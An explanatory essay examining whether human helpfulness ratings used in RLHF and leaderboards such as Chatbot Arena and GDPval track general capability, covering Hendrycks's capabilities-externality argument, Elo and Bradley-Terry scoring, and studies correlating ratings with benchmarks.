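# Do human ratings of usefulness carry information about general capability?

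## The claim, and how usefulness ratings are collected

A usefulness rating is a person's judgement of how helpful an AI system's answer is. Chatbot developers collect many of these ratings, usually as choices between two answers, and use them to rank and train models. Many researchers count this training as alignment work, meaning work to make a system act as people want. In 2022, the machine-learning researcher Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors objected, in separate texts, that training on these choices may also raise a model's general capability, because people prefer smarter models, especially when judging usefulness. General capability means skill that helps with many tasks, such as knowledge, reasoning, planning and coding.

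### From one choice to a trained model

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates format with two answers to a question about how to sleep better. The short answer recommends a regular bedtime, no late caffeine and a quiet, dark bedroom. The long one uses headings and lists, and adds a fixed wake time, morning light, something to do when sleep won't come, and seeing a clinician if the trouble persists. If a rater reads both and picks the long one, the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer are recorded as a pairwise comparison. The record doesn't include the rater's reason, which may have been that the long answer gives better advice or that it looks as if more effort went into it.

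*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected usefulness ratings. The company hired crowdworkers through two online marketplaces. A worker asked a model for help with any task that can be done in text, saw two answers at each turn, chose the "more helpful and honest" one, and continued from there. A conversation typically produced about four comparisons, and the helpfulness data contained roughly 118,000. Some comparisons were within-model pairs, with both answers from one model, and others were cross-model pairs, with answers from two different models. Only a cross-model pair can show directly which model a rater prefers, though one answer in a within-model pair may still be much better than the other.

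The researchers largely let the workers decide what "helpful" means. They told the workers that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred answers with broken web links. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, workers and Anthropic's researchers agreed about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so any single label is very noisy. That alone doesn't make the ratings worthless, because random disagreement averages out over thousands of comparisons. But if most raters share a preference, for confident prose for example, averaging won't remove it.

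Developers normally use ratings after supervised finetuning, in which they train the language model to imitate good answers word by word. They then train a second network, the preference model (or reward model), on the comparisons until it tends to score chosen answers above rejected ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes several answers to each of many prompts, the preference model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. No person needs to read these new answers. The rater's choice about sleep may affect how the language model answers a question about tax, because the preference model learned from that choice.

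Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a preference model. It raises the probability of the long sleep answer relative to that of the short one, using the model's starting probabilities as the baseline. Lambert describes DPO as a simpler solution to the same optimisation problem. With either method, a comparison only ranks the two answers. Training moves the model towards one and away from the other, whereas supervised finetuning gives it an answer to copy.

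### What a score stands for

To get from choices to scores, developers need a rule that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. In the form that *Users as Annotators* (2025) gives, each item has a hidden score $s$, and

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}.$$

Two items with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. An item that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88% chance. Training a preference model means looking for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which amounts to logistic regression on score differences.

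The same rule can rank whole models if each model gets one score. Public rankings usually express that score on the Elo scale, which comes from chess:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}.$$

For a lead of 100 points, the exponent is −0.25 and $1/(1 + 0.562)$ is 0.64, so the higher-rated model should win about 64% of its comparisons. For a 200-point lead, the win rate is 76%. The two formulas differ only in their units. One Bradley-Terry unit is $400/\ln 10$, or about 174 Elo points, and Bai and colleagues use that factor to relate their preference model's scores to their crowdworkers' verdicts.

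Both formulas use only the gap between two ratings, so adding 500 points to every model's rating changes no prediction. An Elo rating of 1,400 has meaning only relative to the pool of models, prompts and raters that produced it. If raters judged every model in the pool to have become more capable by the same amount, the ratings could stay the same.

The formula also leaves open what the score measures. In chess the rules determine who has won, so an Elo rating measures skill at chess more or less by definition. Here each rater decides what counts as winning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, says that the score represents whatever aspects of an answer the raters were using, on the prompts and answers they happened to see. If raters judge by length, the score measures length, and the formula may fit their choices as well as it would if they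 judged by correctness.

### The argument of 2022

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, written for researchers who want to reduce the risk of catastrophe from AI, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) discuss how safety work can go wrong. They imagine a researcher who wants to improve on model A's result on some safety metric. Models B and C both do so, but B has the same general capability as A, while C is more capable. Someone who looks only at the safety metric cannot tell B from C. Hendrycks and Mazeika call C's extra capability a capabilities externality, meaning a gain in general capability that is a side effect of work meant to improve safety. They do not regard capability as bad in itself. A knowledgeable and quick-witted agent may avoid accidents, but it may also do more damage, because being quick-witted does not make it honest or kind.

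Learning from user preferences is one of Hendrycks and Mazeika's examples. Search engines, recommender systems, advertising and machine translation already use human feedback to improve the product. Hendrycks and Mazeika think developers do the same when they train language models on people's choices among summaries, answers and pieces of code, and they cite the work of Bai and colleagues as a case. They argue that training on task preferences, "often styled as 'human values,'" can amount to making models more generally intelligent, because users prefer smarter models. Hendrycks also co-wrote a forum post that year which states that "humans prefer smarter models", especially when they rate usefulness. Both texts state this preference as fact and include no measurement of it.

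The forum post's list of general capabilities includes reasoning and planning, but also helpfulness, informativeness and the ability to carry out clear instructions. If helpfulness counts as a general capability, then ratings of helpfulness carry information about general capability whatever the raters do. The paper's wording is narrower, covering accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning on typical problems and decision-making in typical environments. A reading like this is the one worth testing, because only then could the claim turn out false.

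Both texts advise alignment researchers to model human values directly instead. By human values, Hendrycks and his co-authors mean intrinsic goods, such as pleasure, knowledge and friendship, and what philosophers call normative factors. These are the considerations that many ethical theories share: wellbeing, promises, the wrongness of lying, and duties to particular people. They expect this approach to have a smaller side effect on general capability, because an ethical theory contains much less information about how to write code or summarise a report than a large set of comparisons between summaries does. They concede that work on values can still raise general capability, for example if a researcher teaches a model to weigh consequences by making it better at predicting the world. The advice rested on argument alone in 2022, and whether raters can judge an answer's values without also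 judging its competence is a further empirical question.

The forum post also complains that preferences are inconsistent and depend heavily on the situation. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) develop a related objection at length in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. RLHF and DPO both assume that people's choices maximise an underlying reward function, apart from some random error. (Bradley-Terry is the two-option case of that assumption.) The paper points out that people often depart from this assumption systematically, and that they construct preferences from their reasons and values, so a table of choices is a poor stand-in for the values themselves. It proposes aligning an AI system with norms suited to its social role, such as the ideal of a good assistant. That would probably not satisfy Hendrycks, since a good assistant is presumably a competent one. Ratings could be a poor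 guide to human values without raising capabilities, or could raise capabilities while being a good guide to values.

### Three claims in one

The 2022 argument runs together three claims that call for different evidence:

1. Raters prefer more capable models to less capable ones.
2. Their choices therefore carry information about capability itself, so that a stronger answer would still tend to win if length, tone and layout were equal.
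3. Training a model on those choices raises its general capability.

An invented example shows how usefulness ratings and capability can diverge. Two models answer 100 tax questions. The stronger gets 80 right and the weaker 60, and their mistakes are independent. One group of raters knows tax law, so they pick the right answer when only one model is right and toss a coin otherwise. The stronger model alone is right on 32 questions and the weaker alone on 12, which leaves 56 coin tosses. The stronger model therefore wins 32 + 28 = 60 comparisons on average, a lead of about 70 points on the Elo scale.

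Another group knows nothing about tax and always picks the longer answer. If the stronger model writes the longer answer 60 times in 100, it again wins 60 comparisons, and the leaderboard looks the same. But this group favors the stronger model only because that model tends to write more. If we asked the weaker model to write longer answers, the group's choices would carry no information about capability, and the ranking could reverse.

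Training the weaker model on the choices of the raters who know tax law may not make it more capable, even though those choices carry a lot of information about which model got the sums right. A preference model that cannot do the sums may learn to reward something easier to detect, such as naming the relevant form, which right answers tend to do. After RLHF, the weaker model would then name the form every time and still get 60 questions right.

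Something close to this happened in one of Bai and colleagues' tests of their preference models. The prompt asks how US presidential elections work. One answer admits ignorance and suggests a web search. The other is a fluent account of the Electoral College, but it gives the total number of electors as 270, which is the number needed to win; the total is 538. The researchers had labelled the honest answer as better, but their preference models strongly favoured the fluent one. This was the worst case they found, and people had written both answers, whereas the preference models had trained on model-written text, so it is weak evidence of how often such errors occur. Human raters can make the same mistake. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent textbook, warns that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. A rater who does so is choosing the answer that looks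 more capable. This is compatible with the claim that people prefer smarter models, but it casts doubt on the claim that their choices measure smartness.

Lambert thinks preference training mostly changes style and also brings "a smaller bump in capabilities". He describes it as one of several stages in current practice, alongside reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Developers now have that more direct way to improve a model's mathematics or code, so even if all three claims are true, the capability gain from preference training may be a smaller share of total progress than it seemed in 2022.

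People who collect ratings for alignment research can mistake a gain in usefulness for a gain in safety. Suppose raters prefer a new version of a team's assistant to the old one 60% of the time, and the team reports that the assistant is now better aligned with human preferences. That is true in a sense, but twenty more correct answers on tax would also produce a 60% win rate, with no change in how the assistant treats a lie or a dangerous request, and so would a habit of writing longer answers. The team cannot tell from the win rate alone which of these changes its raters were responding to. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend measuring capability alongside the safety metric and reporting both. Ren and colleagues later applied the same thinking across many models by correlating safety measures, including human ratings, with benchmark results.

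## Blind comparisons of stronger and weaker models

The most direct way to test whether raters prefer more capable models is to show people answers from two models without saying which model wrote which, and count how often they choose the more capable model's answer. The count is harder to interpret if the models also differ in other ways, such as how their developers trained them, and few published tests keep everything except capability the same.

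### Five sizes of one model

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) came close in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. At Anthropic, they compared five language models with about 200 million, 800 million, 3 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. All five had the same basic design and were trained on 400 billion tokens (word fragments) from the same mix of text, mostly web pages and books. Instead of training the models on human ratings, the researchers began every conversation with the same prompt, a set of 14 invented dialogues in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. The prompt's roughly 4,600 words were enough to make each model behave like an assistant, because a language model tends to continue a text in the style it began in.

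The raters were US workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They chose between two answers at each turn, as Bai and colleagues' workers later did, but here the two answers always came from different models. The researchers randomised which model appeared as A and which as B. They also held the speed at which the text appeared to that of the slowest model, since a worker might otherwise have recognised a small model by how fast it wrote. In about 6,000 comparisons, the larger model won these shares:

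| Larger model | against 200M | against 800M | against 3B | against 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800M | 66% | | | |
| 3B | 70% | 60% | | |
| 13B | 87% | 74% | 66% | |
| 52B | 84% | 75% | 66% | 55% |

The larger model won most comparisons in every pairing. When Askell and colleagues fitted Elo scores to these results, the scores rose linearly with the logarithm of model size up to 13 billion parameters. In the direct comparisons, each roughly fourfold increase in size added about 100 points on average. From 13 to 52 billion parameters, the scores barely rose. The 52-billion model won 55% of its comparisons with the 13-billion model, a lead of about 35 points, and did no better than the 13-billion model against the three smaller ones.

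Even the 55% is uncertain. If the comparisons had been spread evenly over all the pairings tested, each pairing would have had about 430, and 55% would be only two standard errors from 50%. Changing the prompt also had an effect of about the same size. The 13-billion-parameter model with all 14 example dialogues won 56% of its comparisons against the same model with only one dialogue.

For models of up to 13 billion parameters, this is good evidence that raters prefer the more capable ones, at least among the weak models of 2021. However, the prompt suited the larger models better. On programming tests, it lowered the scores of the smaller models and raised those of the two largest. Raters may therefore have preferred larger models partly because those models could make use of the prompt's 14 examples. Learning from examples is also a capability, but it is narrower than the general capability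 one might infer from the ranking.

### Why the line went flat

Askell and colleagues did not believe that their two largest models were equally capable. They thought the raters had missed the difference because they had received only simple instructions and had an incentive to finish quickly. Some of their other results also suggest that the larger model was more capable. When they finetuned models of different sizes to tell better answers from worse ones, the larger models did better on every dataset.

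The win rates alone can't show whether the 52-billion-parameter model was better than the 13-billion one. It would beat the 3-billion model exactly as often as the 13-billion model did if it was no better, or if it was better in ways the workers could not see. The workers' requests may also have been too easy to reveal a difference. They chose their own tasks, and a 13-billion model may already write a birthday message that leaves little to improve.

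Further tests could separate these explanations:

- Better-qualified raters, with more time, could judge the same stored answers again. If the 52-billion model's share rose well above 55%, the original workers had been the limit. If it stayed put, either the models were equally good on those requests or the requests were too easy to tell them apart.
- The researchers could add questions with known answers, at several levels of difficulty. If the larger model was right more often but the workers still split evenly, they were missing a real difference. A larger model that pulled ahead only on the hard questions would point to easy requests.
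- Two workers could judge each pair independently. If they usually agreed but each model won about half the pairs, the workers could see differences between the answers and the models were about equally good in their eyes. If they agreed only about half the time, either the answers hardly differed or the workers couldn't tell.

Some evidence from OpenAI suggests that how raters are trained and supervised matters. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) reported that an earlier summarization project had produced models whose summaries the hired labellers liked but the researchers thought fairly poor. For their own project, they gave labellers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. Their labellers then agreed with the researchers on 77% of a sample of comparisons, while the researchers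 agreed with one another on 73%. Bai and colleagues guided their workers less closely, and agreement between workers and researchers was 63%. Summaries are probably easier to judge than open-ended conversations, so the training of raters may explain only part of that difference.

Limits on what raters can detect matter for the 2022 claim. If raters can detect differences in capability only up to some level, their choices carry much less information about capability above that level than below it. The level would depend on who the raters are, how long they have and what they ask for. Today's models are far more capable than a prompted 52-billion-parameter model from 2021, so a team that still uses hurried crowdworkers can't assume that the workers will notice when one model is more capable than another.

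### When the smaller model wins

Stiennon and colleagues also found that a small model could beat a much larger one. Their models summarised Reddit posts in under 48 tokens, and labellers compared each summary with one written by the post's author. Labellers preferred the summary from a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on human comparisons, 61% of the time. They preferred the summary from a model ten times that size, trained only to imitate the authors' summaries, 43% of the time.

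Size helped again when the training method was the same. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on human comparisons did significantly better than a 1.3-billion-parameter one, and raters preferred its summaries to the human-written reference summaries about 70% of the time. Some of that preference was due to length, but after a correction for it, raters still preferred the model's summaries about 65% of the time.

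The best-known reversal is larger. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) finetuned GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had trained to predict the next token of internet text, on answers written by hired labellers. They then used RLHF to train it on the labellers' rankings of model outputs, and called the result InstructGPT. On requests that customers had sent to OpenAI, labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, more than 100 times as many.

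The two models differ in their later training as well as in size, so this result is not a counterexample to the claim that people prefer smarter models. A counterexample would need raters to prefer the less capable of two models with the same later training. OpenAI also hired a second group of labellers who had produced none of the training data. They preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the original raters had not simply learned to like a style they had helped to create.

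GPT-3's training explains much of why it lost. One example prompt in the paper is a request for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for one's career. On a web page, that sentence might be part of a list of writing exercises, so a model trained to continue web pages could reasonably produce another exercise. The labeller would then be comparing advice with a non-answer, and the rating wouldn't reflect what GPT-3 had learned about careers. Ouyang and colleagues note that GPT-3 can answer questions about code, for example, but it needs more careful prompting and usually doesn't follow a plain instruction to do so.

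The InstructGPT researchers also measured how much a better prompt helps. Two of them each spent an hour looking for the text that would best get GPT-3 to follow instructions, and they put the better text in front of every request. Comparing models of equal size, labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with the prompt 71% of the time. In Elo terms, the lead shrank from about 300 points to about 155. A prompt doesn't change a model's parameters, so roughly half of the original lead came from GPT-3 not applying abilities it already had. The other half could have several causes, including further unused ability, a more agreeable style and a real gain in skill. Even with the prompt, labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

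The researchers also finetuned two other versions of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and the same original training, one on FLAN and one on T0, which are large public collections of language tasks with instructions. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues point out that such collections favour tasks that a program can mark, such as classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of what customers asked for. About 57% was open-ended writing and brainstorming. Training on a million examples of the wrong kind of task prepared the models poorly for the requests that labellers were judging.

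Raters don't prefer a model for capability it doesn't apply to the request. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, which measure capability separately from helpfulness. One could still defend the 2022 claim by saying that InstructGPT was more capable because it did better at what people asked. That defense counts helpfulness itself as a capability, as the 2022 forum post did, which makes the claim impossible to test.

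### Professionals as judges

A more recent test used better-qualified raters and gave them much more time. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked people with an average of 14 years' experience in their occupations to turn pieces of their own work into tasks. They produced 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and OpenAI published 220 of the tasks. One task for accountants concerns the profits and losses of a music tour. Most tasks come with files, and the model must produce a finished product such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a report. The average task takes a professional about seven hours.

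The graders worked in the same occupation as the author of the task. They saw the request and the files, and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by a human professional. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Each model attempted each of the 220 tasks three times, and three graders judged every attempt, giving nearly 2,000 verdicts per model.

The graders preferred GPT-4o's work to the professional's in 12.5% of comparisons, o4-mini's in 29.1%, o3's in 35.2%, and that of GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, in 39.0%. OpenAI's models improved at a roughly steady rate over time. OpenAI changed much more than capability between GPT-4o and GPT-5, so this is not a controlled experiment like that of Askell and colleagues. But the results show that expert raters can tell one generation of models from the next, even when all the models are good enough to attempt a day's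 professional work.

The blinding was imperfect. Patwardhan and colleagues did not edit the wording of the answers, so a grader could have guessed the model from the dashes in OpenAI's answers or Claude's use of the first person. Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. Experts also sometimes disagreed, even after an hour's work. Two experts judging the same comparison agreed 71% of the time. When another group of experts looked at tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they put its work ahead of the human's in 23% of their ratings.

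Graders liked Claude Opus 4.1 best, although it was not the most accurate model. They judged 47.6% of its work as good as or better than the professional's. Claude stood out for layout and formatting, while GPT-5 stood out for following instructions and calculating correctly. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) gives win rates by file type. On plain text, where layout matters least, GPT-5 won 22% and Claude 14%. Claude's rate was 46% on PDFs and 48% on PowerPoint files. The tasks also differ by file type, so layout may not fully explain these results.

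A prompt recovered some of the preference GPT-5 had lost, as one had for GPT-3. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs had contained stray black squares. OpenAI wrote a prompt telling the model to convert its pages to images and inspect them before submitting the work. The squares disappeared, and GPT-5's win rate with human graders rose by 5 percentage points.

By 2026 the scores were much higher. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) lists the share of GDPval tasks on which each model won or tied: 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some GDPval scores come from automated judges instead of people, and these can help track progress but are not evidence of what people prefer. OpenAI built an automated grader for the published tasks, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time, and other researchers use language models as judges. *Joules-to-GDP*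 (2026), a study of the economic value that AI systems produce per unit of energy, had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite compare each AI system's work with the professional's.

At these levels, the human professional's work has also become too weak a baseline. A model that wins or ties 85% of the time has little room left to show improvement. The raters may have caused the 2021 plateau, but GDPval scores could plateau even with perfect raters, because the models so rarely lose. Patwardhan and colleagues foresaw this and suggested replacing the professional's work with that of increasingly strong models.

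### Preferences for older models

In GDPval, blinded graders compared work by GPT-5 and GPT-4o with work by human professionals, and GPT-5 did far better than GPT-4o. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and ties are ignored, the published win rates imply that GPT-5 would beat GPT-4o in about 80% of direct comparisons. Some users asked for GPT-4o back when GPT-5 replaced it in OpenAI's ChatGPT app in August 2025, but they knew which model they were using, and people who complain in public are not a random sample of users. Their protests therefore don't show how often users would prefer GPT-4o in a blind comparison. GDPval covers professional tasks, so a user could agree with its graders and still prefer GPT-4o's manner in conversation.

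An older model also beat a newer one on a version of GDPval. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, adapted OpenAI's tasks for its own test and placed GPT-6 Astra about 45 Elo points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol, so Sol's work would be expected to win about 56% of the time. Yet Astra scored higher than Sol on the company's tests of business workflows (69% to 60%) and reasoning about professional documents (31% to 27%). GDPval scores can come from an automated judge, so the 45-point gap doesn't establish that people prefer Sol's work. Artificial Analysis also observed that Astra took 24 turns per task, while Sol took 45. If Astra stopped before it had done its best work, it lost for much the same reason as GPT-3 did.

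## How closely ratings track benchmark scores

To see how closely people's preferences follow general capability, researchers rank many models by human ratings and by benchmark results, then measure how closely the two rankings agree. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) did this for the open chat models of the time. It supplied a measurement missing from the 2022 texts by Hendrycks, one of its co-authors.

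### From a table of scores to one correlation

Ren and colleagues collected the results of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, including GSM8K (school mathematics), MedQA (medical exam questions) and MMLU (questions from many academic subjects). The results form a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. The researchers then reduced each row to a single capability score. An invented table with four models and two benchmarks shows how this works.

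| Model | Knowledge | Maths | Knowledge, standardised | Maths, standardised | Capability score | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40 | 10 | −1.34 | −1.26 | −1.84 | 1,020 |
| Q | 50 | 40 | −0.45 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 1,050 |
| R | 60 | 20 | 0.45 | −0.63 | −0.13 | 1,110 |
| S | 70 | 50 | 1.34 | 1.26 | 1.84 | 1,180 |

The first step is to standardise each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that a test with widely scattered scores doesn't dominate the result. The knowledge scores have a mean of 55 and a standard deviation of 11.2, so P's score of 40 becomes −1.34.

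The next step is to compute the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the columns that spreads the models as far apart as possible when the squares of the weights add up to 1. For two positively correlated benchmarks, both weights are always 0.707, so S scores 0.707 × (1.34 + 1.26) = 1.84. In this example, the component captures 85% of the variance in the table. With twelve benchmarks, the weights differ, and a computer finds them.

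The last step is a Spearman correlation, which compares rankings and ignores the size of the gaps. From lowest to highest, the capability score ranks the models P, R, Q, S, and the raters rank them P, Q, R, S. Q and R are each one place off, so with $d$ for the difference in rank and $n$ for the number of models,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{4 \times 15} = 0.8.$$

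The correlation would stay at 0.8 if S's rating rose to 1,500, but would drop to 0.4 if it fell to 1,100, just below R's. With so few models, reversing the order of two with similar ratings can halve the correlation.

In the real table, the first component captured 70.8% of the variance among chat models, so most of the differences between those models lie along one line from weak to strong. But MATH, a set of competition problems, has a correlation of only 0.615 with the capability score, even though it is one of the twelve benchmarks in that score.

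### The figures of 2024

For human ratings, Ren and colleagues used Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The platform's creators checked the diversity and quality of the questions and votes in *Chatbot Arena* (2024), where they also announced the release of 100,000 votes.

Arena ratings had a correlation of 62.1% with the capability score and 61.5% with training compute, the number of calculations used to train each model. The correlations were higher for MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations meant to reflect human preferences, at 78.7% and 79.8%. But language models judge the answers in MT-Bench, so only the Arena figures are based on human votes.

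To judge whether 62.1% is high, Ren and colleagues compared it with the correlations among the capability benchmarks themselves, which average 67.5% with a standard deviation of 14.3 points. They concluded that, as a goal for developers, these preference measures are very similar to capability benchmarks. That yardstick is generous to the Arena. It compares single tests with single tests, whereas the Arena figure is a correlation with a score built from twelve tests, in which much of the noise of each one cancels out. The twelve benchmarks have an average correlation of 83% with that score, although each has some advantage from being part of it. Tests from outside the score make a fairer comparison:

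| Measure | What decides the result | Correlation with capability score |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | correct answers about long texts | 88.8% |
| MT-Bench | a language model's verdict | 78.7% |
| GPQA | correct answers to graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | human votes | 62.1% |
| AlpacaEval | a language model's verdict | 59.9% |

On these figures, the Arena's correlation with capability was lower than an ordinary exam's, but well above the 40% that Ren and colleagues treat as low.

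The Arena figure is also imprecise. The usual way to get a 95% interval for a correlation $r$ across $n$ models is to take $\operatorname{artanh} r$, add and subtract $1.96/\sqrt{n-3}$, and convert back. With 26 models this gives 0.727 ± 0.409, or correlations from 0.31 to 0.81. Ren and colleagues had to leave out models that were missing from the Arena, and they don't say how many remained. With 20 models, the interval would run from 0.25 to 0.83. Eight of the 26 models are also different sizes of Qwen-1.5, and they provide less evidence than eight unrelated models would. The human data from 2024 are therefore compatible with anything from a weak correlation to a very strong one.

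### Ten assistants from one base model

In a more recent study, *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3, each turn the same base model into an assistant. The base model was from NVIDIA and had about 30 billion parameters. Each agent chose its own data and training methods, and had six days, up to 1,000 hours of GPU time and $300 for its own model calls. Because all ten assistants started from the same model, differences in size or original training can't explain why people liked some better than others.

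The researchers took the gap between the base model and NVIDIA's own finished assistant on each of 12 benchmarks and measured what share of it each assistant closed. An assistant's capability score is the median of those shares. For the human ratings, people at a San Francisco conference and online compared pairs of anonymous answers to their own questions or to questions from a bank. The researchers collected 1,685 votes and kept 1,291 after removing those that failed checks, such as votes cast too quickly for the voter to have read both answers. The ratings use the 795 remaining votes from conversations in which the models could not search the web.

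Benchmark progress and human ratings correlated at 0.73, or 0.72 with style control, a statistical adjustment for length and formatting. Huang and colleagues note that with ten models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.65 to be distinguishable from chance. The 95% interval for 0.73 runs from about 0.19 to 0.93. The assistant that GPT-6 Astra trained came first on both measures, and without it the style-controlled correlation falls to about 0.6.

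Length predicted the ratings about as well as capability did. The longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes, ranging from 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer to 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. An assistant's median answer length correlated with its rating at 0.78, and at 0.72 after style control. These correlations don't show that length caused the higher ratings, since a fuller answer may also be a better one. The agents that trained the most capable assistants may have taught them to explain more.

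Correlations with the human ratings varied widely between individual benchmarks. WildBench, on which a language model judges chat answers, correlated at 0.95, and Arena-Hard, a similar test, at 0.85. SciCode, a test of scientific programming, correlated at 0.82 and GPQA at 0.77. The two mathematics competitions correlated at only 0.10 and −0.30. The overall progress measure includes chat tests as well as exams, so part of its agreement with human ratings may be agreement between two kinds of preference.

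The assistant with the best score on one of those competitions, AIME 2026, answered 66.7% of the problems correctly, against 21.7% for NVIDIA's own assistant, but finished eighth of ten with human raters. It had learned to reason at length before answering, and the website hid that reasoning, so visitors judged only the text that followed. In 8.6% of its answers, the reasoning used up the whole length allowance, and the site had to prompt it for a final answer.

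Some benchmark scores were misleading too. GPQA requires each answer to end with a line in a fixed format. Another assistant omitted that line from 1,504 of 1,584 answers and scored 2.3, though a human reader wouldn't have cared about the omission. Ratings and benchmarks sometimes agree poorly because of how the benchmark is scored.

### Which skills the ratings follow

In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tested 60 models on 44 tasks. They used factor analysis, which is similar to principal component analysis but separates what the tasks have in common from what is specific to each. They found eight factors, which they call skills, and compared models' scores on these skills with their Arena ratings for the 13 models that had both.

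The average of the eight skills had a correlation of 0.73 with the Arena ratings, compared with about 0.86 for a plain average of the task scores and 0.97 for a single task that requires finding and combining facts from Wikipedia. General language understanding and specialist knowledge correlated with higher ratings, but numerical precision and graduate-level reasoning hardly did. A skill combining fine logical distinctions and avoidance of bias correlated with lower ratings, and Maimon and colleagues suggest that models strong in it give cautious, rigid answers. Two models with nearly the same Arena rating, 1,322 and 1,316, had quite different skills.

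Maimon and colleagues conclude that voters favour fluency, brevity and apparent confidence over qualities that take effort to check. This is plausible for confidence, but longer answers won 72% of votes in *RSI Arena*, which is hard to reconcile with a preference for brevity. Voters may also care about the skills they seem to overlook. This kind of factor analysis makes the skills uncorrelated with one another, so their squared correlations with the ratings can add up to no more than 1. If all eight skills mattered equally to voters, no correlation could exceed $\sqrt{1/8}$, or 0.35. With only 13 models, a correlation must reach about 0.55 to be distinguishable from chance. Voters who valued every skill equally would therefore seem to overlook most of them.

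When Maimon and colleagues replaced factor analysis with principal components, the correlation with Arena ratings fell to 0.28. This doesn't necessarily undermine Ren and colleagues, who seem to have used principal components differently. Maimon and colleagues apparently averaged several components, and the later ones often reflect a single odd task. Ren and colleagues used only the first component, which is close to a plain average when all benchmarks are positively correlated, and the plain average had the highest correlation of all. "Capability" can be computed in several reasonable-looking ways, and the choice can affect the correlation more than the raters do.

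*Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) reports much weaker agreement, but its helpfulness rankings came from two preference models rather than people. The study covered over 4,000 models. Among those with at least 70 billion parameters, an unweighted score from five benchmarks correlated at 0.15 with one preference model's ranking and at 0.04 with the other's. Both rankings were based on answers to a test of simple checkable instructions, such as a required word count. These correlations are therefore weak evidence about human raters, especially as the two preference models were meant to score the same quality and gave such different results.

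Gutierrez and colleagues learned a separate weight for each benchmark question from the results of smaller models, then applied the weights to the large ones. The correlations rose to 0.71 and 0.33. Some exam questions evidently predict which answers a preference model will score highly, but an unweighted total obscures this by counting them equally with thousands that don't.

### Other reasons for two rankings to agree

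Even if raters responded only to tone and layout, their ratings could still correlate with capability, because a developer with more money can both train a larger model and pay for better examples of polite, tidy answers. Ren and colleagues' data can't rule out this explanation. Arena ratings correlated as well with training compute as with capability, and compute and capability were themselves 96.5% correlated among base models, which have had no chat training.

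Controlled comparisons are more informative. Askell and colleagues gave five sizes of one model the same prompt, and raters still preferred the larger ones up to 13 billion parameters, so extra spending on chat training can't explain the preference. *RSI Arena* kept the base model fixed and varied the chat training. Spending doesn't explain its result either, because GPU time correlated at −0.21 with the ratings and at −0.01 with benchmark progress. The agents' skill might explain it, since an agent that is good at choosing data for reasoning is probably also good at choosing data for style.

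Comparing each assistant with its earlier version controls for whatever stays constant about each agent. In a second stage, Huang and colleagues gave every agent the votes on its own assistant and three more days of training. Eight of the ten assistants moved closer to NVIDIA's in the style-controlled ratings, but their benchmark results barely changed, and changes in ratings showed little correlation with changes in benchmark results ($\rho$ = −0.19). The largest rating gain went to an assistant whose median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. Ratings can therefore change substantially with little change in benchmark scores, though ten assistants and such small benchmark changes can't rule out a moderate link.

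The correlation also depends on how widely the models range in capability. Ren and colleagues' list ran from a model with half a billion parameters to some of the best open models of 2024, and even a careless rater can tell those apart. Capability scores in the stronger half of the list have less than half the spread of those in the full list. If ratings rose in a straight line with capability and scattered equally around that line everywhere, a correlation of 0.62 across the full list would fall to about 0.34 in the stronger half, even though the raters were just as good at judging those models.

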